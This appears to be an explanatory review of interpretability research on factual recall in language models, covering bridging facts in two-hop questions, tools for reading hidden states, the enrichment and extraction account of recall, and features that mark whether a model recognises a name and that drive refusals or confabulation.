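# Telling known facts from invented ones by how a language model retrieves them

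## What a bridging fact is and how a model's internal states are read

A large language model is a program that continues text, and training stores many facts in its parameters. Some questions require two of those facts at once. The standard example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which calls for "Austin". To reach that answer by reasoning, the model needs the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. This is called a two-hop question. The first hop finds the bridge entity, an intermediate answer that appears in neither the question nor the final answer, and the second finds the requested attribute of that entity. Here the bridge entity is Texas, and "Dallas is in Texas" is the bridging fact. Researchers call it latent reasoning when a model chains the two facts internally, without writing the intermediate step.

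*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) treats each relation as a function. The singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder and Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula, so mother(singer(Superstition)) = Lula. An observer sees the song, both relations and the final name, but never the middle value, Stevie Wonder. Yang and colleagues doubt that a single procedure produces the answer. Several may contribute at once, from matching words that often occur together to recalling one fact and then the other.

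### Four states behind one answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the Dallas prompt correctly, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report. At least four things could lie behind an answer like this:

1. The model knew the bridge entity and used it.
2. The model knew the bridge entity, but the answer did not depend on it.
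3. The model had no stored fact to draw on and guessed.
4. The model held a wrong bridge entity because of a strong association with the subject.

Saying that a model "knew" a fact usually means that it gives the right answer when asked the first-hop question alone. A model that knows a fact in this sense may not use it when answering a two-hop question. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted two-hop questions by whether Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, could answer the component one-hop questions. It could answer both for 1,029 of the two-hop questions, but it still got 420 of those two-hop questions wrong.

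A model can also answer correctly without using a bridging fact it has learned. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. An American actor's name occurs near "United States" often enough that a model could use the association as a shortcut, giving the right country without retrieving Johansson's birth year, 1984.

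The other two states are easiest to see with single facts. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. The model did not recognize the name, but the sentence called for a sport. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. It recognized his name, and the association between him and the paper was real, but the claim that he wrote it was false. If the question had a second hop, such as asking for that paper's first author, the model could retrieve the author correctly and still be wrong about Karpathy. Both replies are confabulations, which are fluent, confident wrong answers given in place of a fact that the model lacks or fails to retrieve.

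Any of the four internal states can produce a right or wrong answer. A model that has correctly found Texas can still get the capital wrong, and a guess among a few options is sometimes correct. Checking the answer against an encyclopedia therefore does not show which internal state produced it.

Asking the model which state it had in mind does not settle this either. That is a one-hop question, and a model that knows where Dallas is will answer "Texas" whether or not it used Texas to reach its first answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation in arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other computing the last digit, but it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

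Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested self-report more systematically on eight models with downloadable parameters. Ferrara altered a model's internal computation in some runs and left it unchanged in others, then asked the model whether anything had changed. No model answered better than chance. A simple classifier reading the same internal states detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. The alterations were artificial and the models fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and other experiments have found more accurate self-report. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that, after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The survey still rates the overall evidence as mixed. For now,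 a model's account of its own reasoning needs to be checked against its internal states.

### From prompt to prediction

Those internal states belong to a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an older open model that many of these studies use, has 28. In each layer two blocks compute an update and add it to the vector. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step as a plain sum:

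$$h_{\ell}(i) = h_{\ell-1}(i) + \text{Attn}_{\ell}(i) + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(i)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state of token *i* after layer *ℓ*, Attn is the output of that layer's attention block, and MLP is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network.

Attention takes a weighted mix of information from the token itself and the tokens before it, and is the only block that moves information between positions. The MLP works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the MLP as a kind of lookup, in which each neuron responds to some pattern in the hidden state and adds a fixed vector in proportion to that response.

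The model predicts the next token by multiplying the last token's final hidden state by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-J). A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. In the Dallas prompt the last token is "is", so anything the model has retrieved about Dallas can affect the prediction only if attention moves it to that position by the last layer. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones only through hidden states, so an observer who can read and overwrite hidden states can inspect or change anything that passes from one layer to the next.

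### Reading a hidden state

The simplest reading tool is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to a hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. Yang and colleagues used it to score how strongly a model recalls the bridge entity. Their score was the log-probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". Because the raw score means little alone, they checked whether it was higher than for the same prompt with "Thriller" in place of "Superstition". The lens needs no training, but it can only decode single tokens and works poorly in early layers.

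In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) use a model to put a hidden state into words. They run the model on a source prompt and copy one token's hidden state at one layer. They then run a second prompt containing a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X", replace the placeholder's hidden state with the copy, and let the model continue the text. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the model wrote about Great Britain when the state came from an early layer, then about the Great Depression, and about the king only when the state came from a later layer.

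One weakness is that the second run can add facts of its own, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. This matters a great deal for bridging facts, because if the copied state holds only "Dallas", the second run may itself supply "Texas". Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this directly with invented people in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They trained the reading model on these people's home countries, favourite foods and other attributes, but took the hidden states from a model that had not been trained on them. A method that reported only what those states contained would have scored zero. Patchscopes produced the "right" attribute 24% to 50% of the time, depending on the attribute. Luck may explain part of this, because the scoring accepted a hit from any of the layers tried, but the reading model was clearly adding facts that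 were not in the copied states.

Patchscopes-style reading can also miss information that is present. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) used 500 two-hop prompts for which the model could name the bridge entity when asked and answered the full question correctly. An untrained reader found the bridge entity in 56.4% of them, and adding a small trained adapter raised this to 91.0%. So failing to find "Texas" is weak evidence that Texas was absent.

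A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether the model will answer correctly. They collect states with known labels, fit the classifier and test it on new cases. Success shows that the states carry something correlated with the label, but this may not be the labeled property itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be detecting which word is present. Similarly, a probe for "the model knows this bridging fact" could be detecting famous names. One check is to compare the probe with a prompt-only baseline, a predictor given only the question's text. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the hidden states have added nothing to the prediction.

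Sparse autoencoders need no labels in advance. Researchers developed them because they believed that most single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, and researchers label each direction, or feature, by looking at the texts that activate it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) lists features active on the Dallas prompt. One responds to mentions of Texas and its towns and raises the probability of outputs such as "Texan". Another promotes the names of capital cities. The labels can be rough. A third feature is labeled "capital (economics)", although the prompt is about state capitals.

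The sum never quite equals the original hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues cite a finding that the leftover error accounts for 1% to 15% of the variance. Lindsey and colleagues used a related method, replacing the MLP neurons with 30 million features, and included the leftover error in their diagrams as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They judged that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

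### Present in the state, or used for the answer

All four reading tools show that information can be decoded from a model's internal states, but they don't show whether the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer in trials where the model had just output the wrong one of about 50 candidate values. The probe recovered the right value with 0.739 accuracy, 37 times the chance rate.

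*Learning to Read Out* (2026) suggests how a hidden state can contain information that the model's output does not use. A probe can read any direction in the hidden state, while the output depends only on the directions fixed by the model's unembedding. A probe can therefore decode information along a direction that the unembedding does not pick up, even though that information has no effect on the prediction. The order in which facts become decodable also does not prove how the model reaches its answer. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, Liu and colleagues could often decode the final answer at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, which does not look like one step feeding the next. They did not see this on two-hop questions.

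Showing that a model uses an internal state requires an intervention. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a hidden state with one from another run and measures how much the output changes. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, applied this method to facts that models had learned by fine-tuning, such as a person's new citizenship in Japan. The models could state the new fact almost every time, but they answered only about 30% of two-hop questions that needed it as the bridging fact. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, Shi replaced the hidden state at the phrase for the person's country with the state from when the model reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, accuracy rose from 0.21–0.28, depending on the training method, to 0.54–0.55. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 0.20 in any of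 the three models. The second hop was therefore working and lacked only a usable bridge entity. Lindsey and colleagues used a related method, swapping features rather than whole hidden states, to confirm that Texas matters to the Dallas answer.

A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret because, as Ferrando and colleagues warn, other components sometimes compensate for the disturbed one, an effect known as self-repair. They also warn that replacing a state with zeros or random noise can push the model into states it never reaches on real text, so a large effect may be an artefact. Copying in a state from a similar, natural prompt reduces this risk.

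Attention blocking sets the attention weight from one token to another to zero, usually over several neighbouring layers, and leaves the hidden states alone. The experimenter then checks whether the model still gives the answer. Geva and colleagues point out that this shows where information travels, not where it is held. Shi used it to find the point at which the second hop has finished using its bridge entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, cutting all attention to the bridge phrase from layer 24 of 28 onward preserved at least 90% of the correct answers. Blocking removes only the direct link between two tokens, so information can still pass through a third.

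### Scoring a detector

A detector of invented facts gives each case a score, and researchers usually grade it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(g_{+} > g_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(g_{+} = g_{-})$$

Suppose a detector gives three invented bridging facts the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two known ones 0.6 and 0.3. Pairing each invented fact with each known one makes six pairs. The invented fact scores higher in four, ties in one and scores lower in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

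In Ferrara's tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no reply on every trial, so every pair was a tie and the AUROC was exactly 0.500. Its confidence in that reply did vary with the intervention, and the AUROC based on confidence reached 0.647.

AUROC does not depend on how common the positive cases are, so if one bridging fact in a hundred is invented, a detector with a high score can still raise mostly false alarms. A single score can also hide differences between kinds of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes associated hallucinations, which are wrong answers driven by a strong stored association with the subject, from unassociated ones, which lack such an association, and recommends reporting detection results separately for each. A detector that ranked every unassociated error above every correct answer, but did no better than chance on associated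 errors, would score 0.75 on an even mixture of the two kinds of error.

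## How a transformer recalls one fact

The main line of research on factual recall goes back to causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL, an open OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". The first run was normal. For the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, so that the model usually lost the answer. For the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its value from the normal run. They scored that state by its indirect effect, the amount of probability that came back:

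$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noised}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about the subject. They supported this by rewriting the weights of a single MLP to insert new facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris.

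Causal tracing locates states that matter, but it leaves open how the model gets from the subject to the answer. Geva and colleagues proposed three steps, based on experiments with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which calls for "Apple", the steps are:

1. Enrichment: early MLP layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the hidden state of the name's last token.
2. Propagation: attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the final token.
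3. Extraction: attention in later layers uses the relation to pull "Apple" out of the subject's state and into the final token's state.

They studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, so this is an account of successful recall.

### Enriching the subject

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a name, such as "Music" in "Beats Music", is the first that can draw on the whole name. Geva and colleagues decoded the hidden state at this token with the logit lens, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. Cancelling the updates from ten consecutive early MLP blocks at this token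 reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

In the Beats Music prompt, enrichment happens before the model can take the question into account, because "is owned by" comes after the name. The MLPs do a general lookup that retrieves the owner among many other items. Words that come before the name can make the lookup more specific. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right club depends on the year. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they took the state of the subject's last token from a prompt with one year and patched it into the same prompt with another year. This raised the score of the first year's club, lowered the score of the second year's club and left the scores of his other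 clubs about the same. A general "2010" adjustment, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the state was specific to Ronaldo in that year.

Newer models also finish this step early, but they don't seem to keep each fact in one layer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the subject's state at one layer by copying it into every later layer, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Reaching that state usually took several layers of processing, and a third of the paths to it in Llama and more than three quarters in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

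For about 80% of facts, Hochman and colleagues also found a second set of layers, usually deeper in the network, that could produce the same attribute. It is unclear whether the models use these backups in normal operation, but they could be one source of the self-repair that complicates patching experiments. The early layer numbers need some care because most of the prompts put the relation before the subject, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", so the model may already have adapted the subject's state to the question.

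The role of MLPs varies between model families too. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Early MLPs mattered most in GPT models and most Llama models, as in the older studies. In Qwen models, early attention seemed to matter more, but the tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, severing the attention layer with the most concentrated effect removed only 8% of the effect measured by causal tracing, while severing the corresponding MLP layer removed 84%. But blocking attention outputs over five layers at a time caused a large drop. Choe and colleagues think information can flow around a single severed attention layer, which would explain the conflicting results. They don't know why the model families differ.

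Mathematically, facts don't have to be stored in only one kind of block. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact in a synthetic task if it has enough attention weights or enough MLP weights. A bridging fact stored in a new model therefore may not be where GPT-2 XL would have stored it.

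### Passing on the relation

The evidence for the second step comes from blocking attention. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final token to the subject's tokens, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the effect at earlier layers. In the example, information from "is owned by" reaches the final token before what the model has retrieved about Beats Music.

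Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, confirmed this order with a more direct test on four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Agarwal took a prompt asking for the capital of France and replaced its final token's state with the state from a prompt asking for the language of France. If the model then answered "French", the final token's state controlled which relation the model applied. To test when it controlled the specific answer, Agarwal used the state from a prompt about the capital of Japan and checked for "Tokyo". In Llama 3 8B, the final token's state began to control the relation at layer 10 and the specific answer at layer 20. The gap was 10 to 16 layers across the four models.

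To check whether the patch simply copied the word "French" from the other prompt, Agarwal also patched in a state from a prompt about the language of Japan. At the middle layers where the relation had the most control, the models answered "French" in 79% to 86% of these tests and copied "Japanese" in at most 11%. At that depth, the final token's state specifies that the answer should be a language but does not yet specify the country. Information about the country was already available at the country's own token, where patching in early layers changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time. The prompts were short templates, and several of the eight prompt families tested grammar, such as past tenses, instead of facts.

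A probe can also read the relation directly. An attention block has several heads, each with its own weights and its own pattern of attention over the tokens. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes on what each head adds just before the model names the answer. The probes identified the right relation out of five with up to 91% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was about 65% when the probes used only what the heads had taken from the last token of the subject. Most of the usable signal about the relation therefore seems to come from elsewhere in the prompt, which fits the second step.

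The division between subject and relation depends partly on reading from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in masked words and can use context from both directions. In one such model, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), attention in the first layer merges the wording of the relation into the subject's state, so what the early MLPs look up already reflects the question.

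### Extracting the attribute

At this stage the final token's state contains the relation, and the state at "Music" contains many facts about Beats Music. Geva and colleagues decoded each attention block's update to the final token and checked whether the top-ranked token matched the model's eventual answer. They called a match an extraction event, and in GPT-2, 68.2% of the prompts had at least one. Blocking the final token's attention to the subject lowered this to 30.2%, and blocking its attention to the relation words lowered it to 31.5%, so extraction depends on both.

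Geva and colleagues tested whether attention simply copies whatever is most prominent in the subject's state by looking up where the answer ranked in that state at each extraction event. Its average rank was 999.5 in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but it ranked first in the attention update, so attention was selecting the answer from far down the ranking. Someone who decoded the state at "Music" and read only the top few tokens could easily miss "Apple", even though the model was about to answer correctly. Part of the gap between the two ranks may be due to the logit lens, which is only an approximation.

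Extraction also depends on enrichment. In another test, giving the later attention blocks the subject's state from an early layer instead of the enriched one reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%. Using early-layer states for the other tokens had a weaker effect, which suggests that the relation words need little processing before the model can use them.

Some of the knowledge seems to be in the attention heads themselves. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone map a token of the subject's name to the answer. But extraction by attention does not fully explain recall, since nearly a third of GPT-2's correct answers involved no extraction event in attention.

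Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, give MLPs a larger role in this last step. They studied models up to Llama-2 7B, with prompts such as "the capital of France is". In their account, attention heads first carry the word "France" to the final token, and a late MLP there converts it into "Paris". At the final token in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the country became prominent at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10. But one of the heads that moved the country could also map countries to capitals by itself, as Geva and colleagues would expect. The two routes can evidently coexist, and their balance may depend on the model and the relation.

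Niwa and colleagues found a similar mixture for facts that change over time. The final token receives information both from the year-specific state of the subject and directly from the year, and MLPs in the upper layers use that information to favor the right club. The contributions of the two routes add up, and the model uses both for most prompts.

Lv and colleagues also found that the last layer tends to lower the score of a correct prediction, which apparently limits overconfidence. A modest final probability is therefore not good evidence that retrieval was weak.

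### Adding up votes

In the three-step account, the relation selects the right attribute from the subject's state. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of the selection in Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, happens by addition instead. Because a hidden state is a sum of updates, they could multiply one head's output by the unembedding matrix and see roughly how much that head raises or lowers each candidate answer. Each such contribution works like a vote, and the score of a candidate *a* is roughly the sum:

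$$z(a) \approx z_{\text{subject heads}}(a) + z_{\text{relation heads}}(a) + z_{\text{mixed heads}}(a) + z_{\text{MLPs}}(a)$$

Subject heads draw mainly on the subject's tokens. Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if the subject contributes more than ten times as much as the relation to the head's effect on the right answer's score. Relation heads are the reverse. They draw mainly on words such as "has the capital city" and raise the scores of many cities by about the same amounts whichever country the prompt names. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. The MLPs at the final token behave much like relation heads and raise the scores of many answers of the right type.

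Subject heads can promote irrelevant attributes. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball", because it extracts a sport from any subject that has one. This usually doesn't cause a wrong answer, because the relation heads and MLPs raise the scores of countries, and only the right country gets a strong boost from both them and the subject heads.

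The dataset was small and hand-written, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. Relation heads may also depend more on the subject in larger models, according to preliminary results. In the models Niwa and colleagues studied, changing the relation did change which heads read the subject's state, and those heads helped produce the answer. So the relation guides extraction, as Geva and colleagues proposed, but the model still adds up partial and sometimes irrelevant contributions.

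A small example with made-up numbers shows why this matters for bridging facts. Suppose a model must complete "Dallas is in the state of" with one of four candidates, including "Cowboys", the name of the city's American football team. The relation column combines relation heads and MLPs, and the example has no mixed heads. Velmora is an invented town, so it gets no subject votes.

| Candidate | Relation votes | Subject votes for Dallas | Total for Dallas | Total for Velmora |
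|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| California | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ohio | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cowboys | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

For Dallas, the relation votes alone would give California and the subject votes alone would give Cowboys, but their sum gives Texas. A softmax over the four totals gives Texas a probability of about 75%.

For Velmora, only the relation votes contribute, and California gets the highest probability, at about 49%. The three states together get 96%, so the model will almost certainly name a state even though it has no information about the town. If the full question asks for the capital of the state containing Velmora, the second hop can then correctly retrieve California's capital, Sacramento.

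Suppose the prompt asks for the birth state of a physicist who spent a long career in California but whose birthplace the model never learned. The relation votes are the same as before, but a subject head misfires and adds 3.0 to California because of the career. California's total is then 5.5 and its probability is about 95%, higher than for the true answer about Dallas. With these numbers, checking for low probability would catch the guess about Velmora but not the mistake about the physicist.

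### When the fact is missing

A fact can be missing because the model has never encountered the subject, or because it has learned about the subject but not the requested attribute. These cases should look different during enrichment. In the first, the MLPs can add little beyond what parts of the name suggest, so the state should contain few specific attributes. In the second, the state should be as rich as usual but lack the requested attribute. A general measure of richness, such as the share of related tokens, would not reveal that gap.

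A distinctive hidden state doesn't prove that a model has stored a fact. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained small models on invented biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 people. These models pass their states through the same layers several times. The states just before the answer distinguished people the models had never seen from one another almost exactly as well as they distinguished people from the training data. But people with the same correct answer, such as the same employer, had more similar states if they were in the training data. For them, the correct answer explained 5% to 17% of the variation between states by the last pass, after subtracting what chance would produce. For unseen people, it explained less than 1%.

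Propagation should look normal whether or not the model knows the subject, because the relation words mean the same thing either way. Agarwal's results suggest that these words control the final token well before anything about the subject does. By the time a missing attribute could make a difference, the model is already set to produce a certain type of answer, such as a state, a language or a company. A clear relation signal at the final token is therefore no evidence that the model has the fact.

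The difference should also appear at extraction. When the subject is unknown, attention heads have no specific attribute to extract, so the answer should depend almost entirely on the relation rather than the subject's tokens. In Lv and colleagues' account, the late MLP would receive an unfamiliar name and could contribute little more than a typical capital. When the subject is familiar, heads may instead extract a related but wrong attribute, which can look much like successful recall. These predictions come from studies of correct answers, though researchers have since compared the pathway in true and false answers.

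There is theoretical support for answers based on the relation alone. Nichani and colleagues analysed how a simplified attention model learns a set of facts. They proved that it passes through what they call a hallucination stage, in which its prediction for subject *s* and relation *r* ignores the subject:

$$\hat{p}(a \mid s, r) \approx p(a \mid r)$$

When asked which state a town is in, a model at this stage would give each state a probability proportional to how often it was the answer in training, regardless of the town. A large language model is far more complicated, but it may behave similarly on facts it has not yet learned.

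Models give this kind of answer when tested with made-up subjects. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions about invented subjects for each of 15 relations. Asked which country Tedoso Hall is in, a model answered "United States". Asked for the constellation of the star Bolo-03459, it answered "Scorpius". It should have declined to answer, which models are more likely to do when they register a name as unfamiliar.

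Models invented answers much more often for some relations than for others, and Lu and colleagues could partly predict which ones. They measured how well a single linear map, plus a constant shift, turns the hidden states of real subjects into those of their answers. The better the map worked for a relation, the more often the models answered instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the map giving a plausible output for any input, including a made-up name. The evidence is only correlational, and relations with good maps may also have a few very common answers, which would make guessing easy. The controls don't fully separate these two explanations. When the models answered questions about real subjects, they were also more accurate on relations with good maps. They may therefore invent answers most readily for the relations they most often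 get right.

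## How a model registers whether it recognises a name

A model asked about an invented place such as Tedoso Hall sometimes declines to answer instead of making something up. This suggests that its hidden states separate names it has learned about from names it has not. Researchers have since found recognition features, internal directions that are active when the model treats a name as known, or as unknown. If these features are reliable, an observer could use them to tell when a model is about to guess a bridging fact.

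### Recognition features in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that the labels contain some errors, because a model can correctly guess an attribute of an unknown name or fail on the few attributes tested for a known one.

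They then used sparse autoencoders to read the hidden state at the last token of each name, and counted how often each feature was active. A feature's separation score for unknown names is

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

where each *f* is the fraction of names in that group on which the feature is active. The score for known names reverses the subtraction. A feature that is active on 80% of unknown songs and 10% of known songs would score 0.7 for songs. To find features that work for any kind of name, Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs and ranked it by its lowest score. They excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, and kept the best known-name feature and the best unknown-name feature in each model.

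The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-name feature on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same contrast appears between "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men", which contain equally ordinary words. On web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features' activity and the probability the model had given each token (0.067 at most). They checked this because famous names are easier to predict, so the features could have been tracking predictability.

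They also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and included Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Unknown-name feature active | Known-name feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but the unknown-name feature did not activate on a quarter to nearly half of the songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data in other contexts, so some of these cases may not be errors. Even so, the feature's inactivity is weak evidence that a model recognises a name.

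### Effects on refusals and attention

To see whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a feature's direction *d* to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here *α* sets the steering strength. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer, and steered at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. With the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost all of the 100 test questions about unknown names. It also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. The known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model confabulate. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when steered with this feature.

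Removing the unknown-name direction from every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state also greatly reduced refusals. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, so Ferrando and colleagues think chat training reused an existing way of recognizing names.

Recognition also affects recall. In the extraction step, attention heads move attributes from the subject to the final token. Ferrando and colleagues identified such heads in Gemma 2 2B. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of them promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering a known name with the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, and steering an unknown name with the known-name feature increased it. An unrecognized name therefore contributes less to the final token, so the answer depends more on the relation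 words.

The effect on attention was less consistent in other models. Ferrando and colleagues compared each recognition feature with ten random features. The unknown-name feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the random features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 9B, it lowered attention significantly more than only one, although the second-best unknown-name feature did so for nine. The effects on refusals were also weaker in the two larger models, and in Llama the known-name feature did not reduce refusals.

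### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how recognition features connect to a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features activate or suppress one another on a single prompt.

Given the bare text about Michael Batkin, the model had named pickleball. When the same thing was put to the model as a user's question, it apologized and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. In the graph for the start of this apology, sports-related features pushed the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features are typically active when the assistant says it lacks information or questions the premise of a request.

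The "can't answer" features got part of their input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, which suggests that "can't answer" is on by default. The rest came from unknown-name features, which also seemed to be on by default for any name, since a generic feature for first names helped activate them. On this account, the model declines to answer about Batkin because nothing about him turns the default off, and it needs no special signal that he is unknown.

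When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". Its "can't answer" features were weak or inactive because features specific to Jordan had activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed them. The Jordan features also supported the word "basketball", as did general features for naming a sport, much as the subject and relation both contribute to the answer in the additive account of recall. Whether the model answers and what it answers thus depend on partly separate pathways.

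Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features. When they activated the known-answer and known-entity features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unknown-name features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline, although under this account it should push the model toward declining.

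### How much the features do at normal strength

Most of these interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity on the same prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their published cases also come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked well. Attribution graphs treat the model's attention patterns as fixed, so they can't show whether recognition changes attention in Claude as it does in Gemma.

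Ferrando and colleagues also steered with a vector about twice as long as the hidden state itself. Their examples for Leo Barnhorst, a player Gemma 2 2B does not recognise, show how erratic the results can be. Without steering, the model's output gave his birthplace as Berlin. At a strength of 200 the output was a refusal, at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it was a garbled sentence about baseball.

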